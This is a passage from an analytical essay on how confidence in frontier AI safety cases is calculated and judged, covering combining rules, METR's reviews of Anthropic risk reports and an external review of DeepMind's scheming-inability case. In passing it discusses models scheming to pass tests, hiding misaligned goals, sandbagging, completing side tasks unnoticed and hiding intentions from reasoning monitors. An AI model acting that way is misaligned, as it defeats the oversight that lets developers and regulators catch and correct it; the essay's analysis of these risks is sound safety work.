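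Wherever the prior comes from, the assessor must not count the same evidence twice. If she is 96 per cent confident after 10,000 clean tests, then uses that figure as her prior and includes those tests again, her confidence will rise to 98.5 per cent without her having learned anything. This can easily happen by accident when one team's confidence rests on test results that another team later cites as new evidence. Writing the prior down before testing begins helps to prevent it.

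### The frequentist complaint

A frequentist would object that using a prior lets opinion into what should be a measurement. In the example that ended at 96 per cent, 10,000 clean tests multiplied the odds by about 2.7, while starting at 90 per cent instead of 50 multiplied them by nine. A developer free to choose its prior could pick one high enough to pass. The 95 per cent confidence level of a classical bound doesn't depend on what anyone believed beforehand.

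Bayesians reply that a board that needs a credence must have a prior, even if it doesn't state one. Zhao and colleagues note that when no test has failed, the classical calculation differs by one test from the calculation whose prior treats all failure rates as equally likely. A board that reads a 95 per cent confidence level as a 95 per cent credence is therefore reasoning almost as if it had started with that prior. It has assumed, without saying so, that before any tests there was only a 1 in 10,000 chance of the failure rate being as low as 1 in 10,000. That assumption may be sensible for some models and far too pessimistic for others.

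The reply is right that a board needs assumptions to turn a classical bound into a credence, but that does not make a developer's own prior trustworthy. For ordinary failures, the developer can answer much of the complaint by publishing the likelihood ratio separately from its prior. A regulator who thinks 50 per cent is a fairer prior than 90 can then calculate that 10,000 clean tests justify 73 per cent confidence instead of 96.

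Publishing the likelihood ratio helps much less with scheming, because the ratio depends on how often a scheming model would pass the tests, which is a matter of judgement. Researchers can try the tests on models they have trained to deceive, but Greenblatt expects that test cases resembling real scheming will be hard to build.

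## How much confidence a safety argument can carry

A credence about what a test shows supports only one claim in a safety case. Other claims may concern how quickly staff would notice an attack or whether managers would switch off a profitable model, and reviewers will be more confident in some than in others. A board wants a single figure for its confidence in the top-level claim, so the developer needs a rule for combining reviewers' confidence in the individual claims.

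### Multiplying confidence or adding doubts

Suppose a conclusion follows if all of its sub-claims are true. If the sub-claims are independent, so that learning that one is true doesn't change the probability of another, the product rule gives the confidence that all *n* of them are true:

*c* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ

If two sub-claims are independent, a reviewer who is 95 per cent sure of one and 90 per cent sure of the other is 85.5 per cent sure that both are true.

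A more cautious rule, the sum of doubts, does not assume independence. The doubt *d* in a claim is 1 minus the confidence in it. The probability that at least one sub-claim is false can't be more than all the separate doubts added together, so

*c* ≥ 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ)

This bound, known as the Fréchet lower bound, is zero if the doubts add up to more than 100 per cent. In the example, the doubts are 5 and 10 per cent, so the reviewer can be at least 85 per cent sure that both sub-claims are true. The probability that both are true is exactly 85 per cent if they can't both be false. It can't be higher than 90 per cent, because it can't exceed the probability of the less probable sub-claim.

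Both rules calculate the confidence that every sub-claim is true. The conclusion might be true even if a sub-claim is false, since a system can be safe when the argument for its safety fails.

### Seven days to take a model offline

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI developed a method for building safety cases called Assurance 2.0. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they explain that reviewers calculate confidence only after two other checks. The reviewers first check that the evidence is good enough and that the conclusion follows from it. Then they look for defeaters, specific doubts that would undermine a step in the argument, and answer each one or accept it as a negligible risk. A step can also have a side-claim, a condition that must hold for the step to work, such as a test resembling real use.

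Barrett and colleagues applied an earlier version of the method to part of their cyber-misuse case, which they based on a 2024 template by Arthur Goemans and colleagues. One sub-claim was that the system poses no risk of novel kinds of attack. A developer can't test for attacks nobody has thought of, so the argument relies on a quick response instead. It claims that the developer would take the system offline within seven days of a novel attack, and that such an attack would not do more than $1 billion of damage in that time. The seven-day claim depends on three others:

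- monitoring detects every novel attack within one day;
- the developer revises its safety case within five days of detection;
- the developer takes the system offline within one day of finding that the top-level claim has become false.

Each of these has a side-claim about its evidence, and a further side-claim is that no time passes between the steps, making seven components in all. The table shows the invented figures that Barrett and colleagues used as an illustration.

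| Claim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revision | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Removal | 80% | 70% | 56% |

They were also 80 per cent confident that there would be no delay between steps. Multiplying this by the last column gives 17 per cent confidence in the seven-day claim. The seven doubts add up to 150 per cent, so the sum-of-doubts method gives zero confidence.

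Barrett and colleagues then asked how confident a developer would have to be in each component to reach 95 per cent overall. If all seven have the same confidence *p*, the product rule requires *p*⁷ = 0.95, and the sum of doubts requires 7(1 − *p*) = 0.05. Both give about 99.3 per cent.

They doubt that anyone could be so sure of such claims. Attackers try to avoid detection, and some have exploited security flaws for long periods without being noticed. The claim about removal is a prediction about whether executives would follow an emergency plan that costs their company money. These seven components are also only a small part of the case. If the whole case had 70 components, each at 99.3 per cent, the product rule would give about 60 per cent confidence in the case, and subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100 per cent would give about 50.

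### A panel of fifty simulated experts

To estimate probabilities for individual claims, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. They replaced the experts with fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which played 40 roles, including economists and policy analysts. The panel stopped when the standard deviation of its answers fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to the simulated experts whose answers had varied least between rounds.

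They tested the procedure on 100 yes-or-no questions posted on the forecasting site Metaculus after 1 December 2023. The model's training data ended in October 2023, and the answers were known by the time of the study. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the Metaculus forecasters, although the forecasters could use later news. The panel was wrong more often when the simulated experts disagreed more, but this result fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.053).

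This is weak support for using the panel in a safety case. Performance on general forecasting questions may be a poor guide to performance on questions about a company's emergency plan. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing anything about a particular question, by always giving the overall proportion of "yes" answers. And because all fifty experts were the same model, they probably made many of the same mistakes. The procedure gives similar answers when repeated, which makes it easier for an outsider to check, but those answers could be consistently wrong.

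Barrett and colleagues asked the panel about eight defeaters from the template. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62 and 73 per cent, including 67 per cent for the objection that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down. It gave 19 per cent to the eighth, that a model might scheme and get around fine-tuning. If the eight were independent, the probability that none of them holds would be about 0.03 per cent, and it can't be more than 27 per cent however they are related. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to remove or reduce most of these problems, but a case that starts with such large doubts is far from 99.3 per cent confidence in each part.

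The calculations may be more useful for comparing improvements than for judging a whole case. In the seven-day example, answering a doubt about detection would raise overall confidence from 17 to 25 per cent, while answering one about shutdown would raise it only to 20. A developer could reasonably investigate detection first without believing that 25 per cent is accurate.

### What the 99.3 per cent depends on

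The required 99.3 per cent follows from the product rule if all seven components have to be true, are equally certain and are independent. If they were all true or all false together, 95 per cent confidence in each would be enough. The real requirement may lie between these figures, because monitoring, revision and removal could depend on the same team and budget. It can't be below 95 per cent, since overall confidence can't exceed confidence in the weakest component.

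The result also depends on how many conditions the developer writes down. Suppose one company lists five conditions for its monitoring to work and is 98 per cent sure of each. The product rule gives it about 90 per cent confidence in its monitoring. A competitor that writes only "our monitoring works" can assign that single claim 98 per cent, so the more thorough company gets a lower score for the same system. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the calculated figure for this, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective and make cases harder to compare.

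An argument could justify more confidence by using two separate lines of evidence that each support the same claim. Adding the second should increase confidence in the claim, whereas the product rule would reduce it.

### Why Bloomfield and Rushby changed their rules

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product rule or the sum of doubts for general use. They object mainly that confidence falls with every step towards the top-level claim, so the final figure is always very low and is a poor measure of how good the argument is. They now choose a rule according to why a step has several sub-claims. The reviewer considers how the main claim could be false and estimates how much of that doubt each sub-claim removes.

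In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a reviewer uses two methods to check the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning instructions that should never run but might after a fault. Testing makes her 95 per cent confident, and static analysis, which examines the program without running it, makes her 90 per cent confident. If the two methods have independent weaknesses, the remaining doubt is the product of the separate doubts, 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so her confidence is 99.5 per cent. They then multiply this by her 90 per cent confidence in the side-claim that the methods really are diverse and independent, which lowers it to about 89.6 per cent.

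That last step seems wrong, because the reviewer was 95 per cent confident from testing alone and could raise the final figure by ignoring the static analysis. If the two methods share their weaknesses, she still has the test results, so a better calculation is 0.9 × 99.5 + 0.1 × 95, or about 99 per cent.

Multiplying the doubts has a more serious problem, because both confidence figures include what the reviewer believed before she saw any evidence. Suppose she was already 90 per cent confident. Static analysis left her confidence unchanged, so it provided no evidence either way, and testing raised it to 95 per cent. She should therefore end at 95 per cent, not the 99.5 per cent the rule gives. If she had started at 50 per cent and each result alone had brought her to the same figures, she should end at 99.4 per cent, close to the rule's answer, provided the results were independent given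 the truth. A safety team that was confident in its model from the start could therefore become far too confident by applying this rule to several pieces of weak evidence.

A different rule applies when the sub-claims cover separate situations. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system with two hazards and divide the risk into three parts.

| Situation | Share of the risk | Confidence that the system handles it |
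|---|---|---|
| Hazard 1 alone | 60% | 90% |
| Hazard 2 alone | 30% | 95% |
| Everything else, including both together | 10% | 80% |

The overall confidence is the weighted average, 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 95 + 0.1 × 80 = 90.5 per cent. Multiplying by 99 per cent confidence that the three situations are separate and cover everything gives 89.6 per cent. The product rule would have given 68 per cent before that adjustment.

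Averaging makes sense if only one of the three situations will arise and nobody knows which. But if people use a model a billion times, all three will probably arise. In that case, the claim that the model will handle all of them can't be more than 80 per cent likely, because the reviewer is 80 per cent confident that it will handle the hardest one.

Bloomfield and Rushby also returned to the seven-day example. Detection, revision and removal must happen in order, and the confidence in each assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so multiplying these confidences is exactly right. The result is 21.8 per cent before the allowance for delays. The new method therefore does not help this argument, and the 99.3 per cent requirement still applies.

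Suppose a reviewer has 90, 85 and 80 per cent confidence in three sub-claims. The result depends heavily on which rule she uses:

| How the sub-claims support the conclusion | Overall confidence |
|---|---|
| All must be true, and nobody knows how they are related (sum of doubts) | 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent (product rule) | 61% |
| They cover separate situations with weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent | 86.5% |
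| They remove the same doubts, so only the strongest counts | 90% |
| They remove doubts independently (product of doubts) | 99.7% |

A developer that wants to report high confidence has an incentive to describe its evidence as independent support for one claim, so reviewers should ask it to justify its rule for combining the evidence as carefully as the figures.

### Counterexamples to numerical confidence

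In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined twelve ways of calculating confidence. For many of these methods, they slightly changed an example from the method's supporters and got an implausible result. Bloomfield and Rushby reply to three kinds of counterexample that could affect their own approach.

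**Averaging confidence across claims can hide a weak one.** Suppose a conclusion needs twenty sub-claims, and reviewers are 99 per cent sure of nineteen but only 1 per cent sure of the last. The average is still 94 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that reviewers would reject a claim that is almost certainly false before calculating the average. This deals with the extreme case, but if reviewers were 60 per cent sure of the weak claim and accepted it, the average would be 97 per cent, although the probability that all twenty claims are true could not exceed 60 per cent.

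**Dividing a claim can change the average confidence.** If a developer has 95 per cent confidence in one claim and 50 per cent in another, the average is 72.5. Splitting the first claim into ten parts, each held at 95 per cent, raises the average to 90.9 without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived. They say that arguments of this kind usually divide naturally, and that a tenth of a test campaign would justify less confidence than the whole. A simpler answer is to divide the original claim's weight among the ten parts, which keeps the average at 72.5, but someone still has to choose the weights.

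**A vital condition may barely affect the calculated confidence.** One method gave 89.5 per cent confidence that a system was safe when reviewers were 85 per cent sure that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the 85 per cent to 0.01 per cent, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the completeness of the list as a side-claim and multiply by the confidence in it, which gives 76.5 per cent in the first case. In the second, they would reject the argument before calculating anything. This is the most convincing of their three replies because it fixes the calculation.

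These replies do not answer a broader criticism. Graydon and Holloway objected that supporters of such methods typically offer an example in which the calculation gives a plausible answer. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone should recommend them for deciding whether to use a critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby also offer worked examples, but do not test whether their figures lead to better decisions.

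Many practitioners are sceptical of quantitative methods too. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews in which 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of them and one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby hope to persuade sceptics by using numbers only to supplement other kinds of review, for example to compare two arguments or decide where more work would help. Those are reasonable uses for a rough figure, but a board would need the validation that Graydon and Holloway asked for to know whether 95 per cent confidence is justified.

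### Dangers that nobody wrote down

No rule for combining claims can account for a danger that the developer left out of the argument. Feakins and colleagues, safety assurance researchers in York, think frontier AI safety cases are especially prone to such omissions because they concentrate on the decision to deploy. Developers test a finished model and argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. The researchers point out that an aircraft maker argues that a plane is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout the design process, not just because it didn't crash in tests.

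For an AI model, the equivalent would include decisions about what to leave out of the training data, how to train the model, and how to monitor it until it goes out of use. OpenAI's September guidelines partly address this criticism because they call for a safety argument about training, but they exclude deployment, so someone would still have to connect that argument to deployment.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise the template behind the seven-day example. It supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly with evidence, without an argument explaining why the evidence is enough. (Barrett and colleagues supplied an argument, but said they did not consider it a strong one.)

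Safety cases can also be weak in how they decide what counts as a hazard. Some frontier AI safety cases consider only catastrophes, defined for instance as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model trained towards the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that level, and who decides. They warn that without a systematic search for hazards, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

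One proposal is for developers to list hazards, eliminate those they can, and reduce the likelihood or severity of the others. A named person or organisation then accepts whatever risk remains. One such hazard is a model's knowledge of dangerous weapons. A developer can't remove all information about them from the training data because there is too much data, so it trains the model to refuse harmful requests. That training is imperfect too, so the developer adds further safeguards and records the remaining risk.

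This would make omissions easier to find, which matters more than refining the arithmetic. The comparison with aircraft may not hold, because aircraft engineers can often explain why a design choice makes an accident less likely, while AI developers may know only that a training method improved test results. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work well for frontier AI, and they do not calculate confidence in their own example of a safety case.

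### When the argument itself is wrong

A developer can also list every hazard and still make a mistake in its reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that such mistakes matter most when an expert calculates a very small risk. The calculation gives the probability of a disaster assuming the argument is sound. But the underlying theory may be wrong, the model may not fit the situation, or someone may have made an arithmetic error. If any of these is much more likely than the calculated disaster, the figure is a poor guide to the real risk.

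They used the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as a test case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies their argument to physics experiments, reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of disaster probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reasoning behind such a figure is flawed, and a 1 in a billion chance of disaster if it is. The overall probability of disaster is then about 10⁻¹², still tiny but 10²⁸ times the calculated figure.

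The earlier formula for combining a safety claim with confidence in it, *ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*, works for failure rates too. Take a developer that is 95 per cent confident that its model fails once in 10,000 uses, and thinks the rate would otherwise be 1 in 10:

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.000095 + 0.005 = 0.005095

The overall failure rate is about 0.5 per cent, about fifty times the rate the developer claimed. The table shows how the overall rate would change if the developer were more confident in its claim or claimed a lower rate.

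| Confidence in the argument | Overall rate if the claim is 1 in 10,000 | Overall rate if the claim is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| 99% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 99.9% | 0.020% | 0.010% |
| 99.99% | 0.011% | 0.0011% |

At 95 per cent confidence, claiming a rate a hundred times lower has almost no benefit. The developer would gain much more by having someone check its argument for mistakes.

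The assumed rate of 1 in 10 matters as much as the 95 per cent. If the failure rate were only 1 in 1,000 when the argument is wrong, the overall rate would be about 1.5 in 10,000, not far above the claimed rate. If the model failed every time the argument was wrong, the overall rate would be 5 per cent. A developer therefore has to explain how badly things could go if its main argument is wrong, and the explanation can't rely on the same assumptions as that argument. A limit on what the model can access might still work when the developer has misjudged the model's aims, but only if it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

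A developer has to be very certain of each component of its argument before the claimed failure rate means much. In an argument like the seven-day example, 99.3 per cent confidence in each of seven components would give the developer its 95 per cent confidence in the whole argument, and so an overall failure rate fifty times the one it claimed. To bring the overall rate down to twice the claimed rate, it would need about 99.99 per cent confidence in each component.

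## How outsiders should weigh a developer's confidence

If a developer is 95 per cent confident in its safety argument, a regulator who hasn't seen the evidence has little reason to be equally confident. Often she has only the published statement to go on, and it should reassure her less the more likely the developer would be to publish the same statement about a dangerous model.

### What the statement adds

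Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk from a new model is not "very low". She also thinks the developer would call the risk very low in 95 per cent of cases where it is and in 70 per cent of cases where it isn't. (These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.) Among 1,000 such models, 900 would have very low risk, and the developer would say so for about 855 of them. It would also call the risk very low for about 70 of the other 100. The developer would therefore be wrong about 70 of the 925 models it called very low risk, or 7.6 per cent, so its statement lowers the regulator's doubt only from 10 per cent to 7.6.

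The 70 per cent figure includes honest mistakes as well as exaggeration. If a developer never lies but its tests miss 70 per cent of dangerous models, its reassurances are equally weak evidence of safety.

The regulator learns far more if the developer doesn't say "very low". The developer would withhold that rating from 45 models that deserve it and 30 that don't, so her doubt would rise to 40 per cent. On these figures, Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" in August should have worried outsiders more than any of its earlier ratings should have reassured them. Outsiders learn less from such a change if a developer sometimes raises a rating out of caution, because it then withholds "very low" from more models that deserve it.

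The table shows how the regulator's doubt depends on the 70 per cent, if everything else stays the same.

| How often the developer would say "very low" when it is false | Regulator's doubt after reading the statement |
|---|---|
| 95% | 10% |
| 70% | 7.6% |
| 20% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

A developer can make its safety claim more informative only by making the claim harder to publish if it is false. It can announce before testing which results would make it abandon the claim, and then publish the results whatever they are. It can also let outsiders examine the evidence and protect employees who report that a statement is wrong. Fines would discourage dishonesty and carelessness, but they would not prevent mistakes that nobody could have caught. Repeating the claim in a second document adds almost no evidence, because a developer that would publish a false claim in one document would probably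 publish it again in another.

### Trusting an expert who has an interest

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between experts when she can't judge the subject herself. He suggested five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give, and how well they answer their opponents;
- whether other experts agree;
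- what people who can judge expertise think of them;
- their interests and biases;
- their past record.

A developer's confidence deserves less weight because the developer earns money from the models it calls safe. It publishes its arguments but often not the evidence behind them, so a regulator can see that Anthropic has answered an objection without being able to tell whether the answer is true.

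Agreement from other experts is more promising, but Goldman warned that a second expert's agreement is evidence only if she might have disagreed had the first been wrong. Suppose a reviewer would endorse 95 per cent of the developer's true statements and 30 per cent of its false ones. Her endorsement lowers the regulator's doubt from 7.6 to 2.5 per cent. If she would endorse all of the developer's statements, true or false, the doubt stays at 7.6 per cent. Even an honest reviewer may be closer to the second case than she realises if she sees only the developer's own account of its tests.

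### When the developer and an outsider disagree

Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people who start with the same prior must have equal credences in a claim if their current credences are common knowledge, even if they have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows it, and so on indefinitely.

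To prove this, let *C* be everything that is common knowledge between the two people, and let *p* be the first person's credence in the claim. *C* is consistent with her having seen any of several pieces of evidence, but her credence must be *p* in every case, because otherwise *p* would not be common knowledge. The probability of the claim given *C* is an average of her credences over those cases, so it is also *p*. By the same reasoning, it equals the second person's credence, *q*. They share a prior, so the claim has only one probability given *C*, and *p* = *q*.

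If a developer puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and a regulator who has heard this still puts it at 1 in 100, at least one of Aumann's conditions has failed. They may have different priors, which is likely for a risk like scheming. The regulator may also doubt that 1 in 10,000 is the developer's real credence, and she has good reason to if the developer profits from her believing it. If the developer uses a phrase like "very low" instead of a number, she doesn't even know what credence it is claiming.

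Agreement between a developer and a regulator wouldn't show that they had made good use of their evidence, either. Suppose two people each look at a different fair coin, and neither sees the other's. Each has a credence of 1/2 that the coins show the same face. They learn nothing by sharing these credences, so they continue to agree on 1/2, but they would know the answer if each said which face they saw. A regulator should therefore ask for a developer's evidence as well as its credence.

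Philosophers have also argued over what to do when you disagree with an epistemic peer, someone who has equally good evidence and is equally good at assessing it. In an example from David Christensen, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. They have been right equally often in the past, so he thinks each should be about as confident in the other's answer as in her own. Thomas Kelly replies that it also matters who reasoned correctly. If the evidence supports $43, the friend who worked that out has a better reason for her answer than the other has for hers.

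A developer has seen more evidence than a regulator, which is a reason to defer to it, but it also benefits if the system is judged safe, which is a reason not to. The regulator would be unwise just to average their two estimates. If the regulator puts the risk at 1 in 100 and the developer puts it at 1 in 10,000, the average is about 1 in 200, and it would still be about 1 in 200 if the developer had claimed 1 in a billion. Another common method is to multiply the two figures and take the square root, but that would let the developer make the result as low as it liked by claiming a smaller number.

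Christensen's view includes a useful rule, which is to judge the reliability of someone you disagree with on grounds independent of the dispute. For a developer, those grounds include its incentives and what happens when somebody checks its work.

### The conclusion, the evidence and the developer

Someone checking a developer's work can ask whether the risk is as low as the developer claims, whether the evidence offered is enough to show this, and whether the developer is reliable when it reports things nobody else has seen. The answers can differ, because a true conclusion can rest on poor evidence and a scrupulous developer can be wrong.

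In its reviews of Anthropic, METR rates its agreement with each claim separately from the reasoning and information behind it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from using these models inside Anthropic was very low, and thought the evidence was rigorous enough overall to support that conclusion.

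METR also made some attempt to test Anthropic's reliability. It sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that the model had never been seen deliberately performing badly on tests. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. METR had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

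In one checklist answer, Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model punished for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which would make its reasoning a poor guide for monitors. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself, but its first answer to an important question was not dependable. An outsider who read only the finished report would not have known about the first answer or the correction.

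In its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR again accepted Anthropic's conclusion, that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. Anthropic thought the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR was uncertain, because the model might recognise the tests and because METR knew of minor misbehaviour the tests had missed. METR added that it would have been less confident in the conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

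New information can reassure outsiders about a model but lower their confidence in its developer. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed. It later told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

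### A survey of sixteen employees

The two kinds of verdict differed most in May 2026, over Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Most of Anthropic's own tests had become too easy to show the model's limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

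METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists several faults in the survey. The most serious is that the lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who thought the chance was 40 per cent would have produced the same result as sixteen who thought it was 1 per cent, so the survey could not show that the chance was very low.

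The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs on whether the model had reached a more dangerous capability level, and the key question came under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge such things accurately. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but the tools had made them slower.

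Five of the sixteen participants at first chose an answer above the lowest. Three thought it likely that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But Anthropic did not question the eleven whose answers suggested less risk, so the follow-up could only make the model look less risky. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a "no".

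Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research greatly without automating all of it, for instance by running every experiment while people chose the direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, but did not argue that AI research would be automated first.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but concluded that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of public use, no one had credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

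That second piece of evidence is fairly strong for this particular risk, because a company that had automated its research would probably have boasted about it. In March, METR had used quiet months as evidence against sabotage, but they are much weaker evidence for that purpose because a model with hidden aims might wait. In both cases the evidence came too late to inform the decision to release Opus 4.6. METR's agreement in May is a good reason to believe the conclusion, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was justified in being so confident in February.

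METR wrote two versions of the May review, one on the report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. It recommends the first to readers. This is sensible, because a review of a corrected report leaves out the mistakes an outsider needs to know about when deciding how far to trust the next report.

In November, there was still a gap between the conclusion and the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

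By then METR had seen far more of the evidence, but readers had not. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), the source of METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so make the risks worse. His argument is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers must trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR itself thought had several plausible interpretations.

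### Reviewing Google DeepMind from outside

Reviewers of a safety case from Google DeepMind had the opposite problem, because they saw no confidential information. In that safety case, Mary Phuong and colleagues argued in 2025 that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. They claimed that to cause such harm, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. They tested for both and concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the necessary abilities.

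Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind only clarified the top-level claim beforehand and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, the method Bloomfield developed with Rushby.

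The reviewers found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they had to supply their own definition, which included any single incident that cost more than $1 billion. The case covered "internal deployment", but they couldn't tell whether this meant deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything or had written it only as research.

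The reviewers also looked for cases of severe harm that had required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million, which is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. These cases show that one change can cause enormous damage before anyone reacts, which makes it doubtful that a model would need exceptional stealth. But both were accidents, so they don't show that a saboteur could have done the same and escaped notice.

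The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on those tests, but only weakly supported the more important claim that the model lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. The reviewers declined to quantify these judgments because the likelihoods would have been too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

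The reviewers judged the evidence and did not claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. They applied the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant the case only as research. Some of their criticisms concern the argument's format, and an argument can break the rules of one notation without being wrong. The undefined terms are a more serious problem, because nobody can check a claim about severe harm without knowing what counts as severe.

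Several of their recommendations would help with any developer's safety case:

- The developer should state which decision the case supports, what system and setting it covers, and how long it remains valid.
- Reviewers should work out for themselves how the system could cause harm before they read the developer's account, and should do so individually before discussing it.
- They should build the best argument they can that the system is not safe to deploy.
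- The developer should say how confident it is in the top-level claim, or at least which parts of the case it considers weakest.
- Where evidence has to stay secret, the developer should say that it exists and what part it plays, and show it to trusted reviewers if possible.

The second recommendation is relevant to Goldman's point about agreement. A reviewer's agreement is worth more if she has first formed her own view of the dangers, because she is then more likely to disagree if the developer has overlooked one.

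### Independent audit

Outside review has so far happened mostly because developers allowed it, and current US law requires little more. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. They say its approach is to trust companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. They think California still needs to strengthen the network of organisations that can check those claims.

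Other states are going further. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that large developers must register with New York by 1 January 2027, and that a new centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced AI systems. Tam's *United States* reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and that proposals in Congress for mandatory audits have not yet become law. The Illinois audits will check only compliance, so a company with a poor safety framework could pass one even if its model were dangerous.

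The FRONTIER Act, a proposal in Congress that OpenAI supports, would place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic has already started doing this voluntarily. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions. For METR's March and May reviews, Anthropic had kept the right to veto publication, but it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if a review was never published.

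Better access does not remove the conflicts of interest. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would generally bar anyone from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

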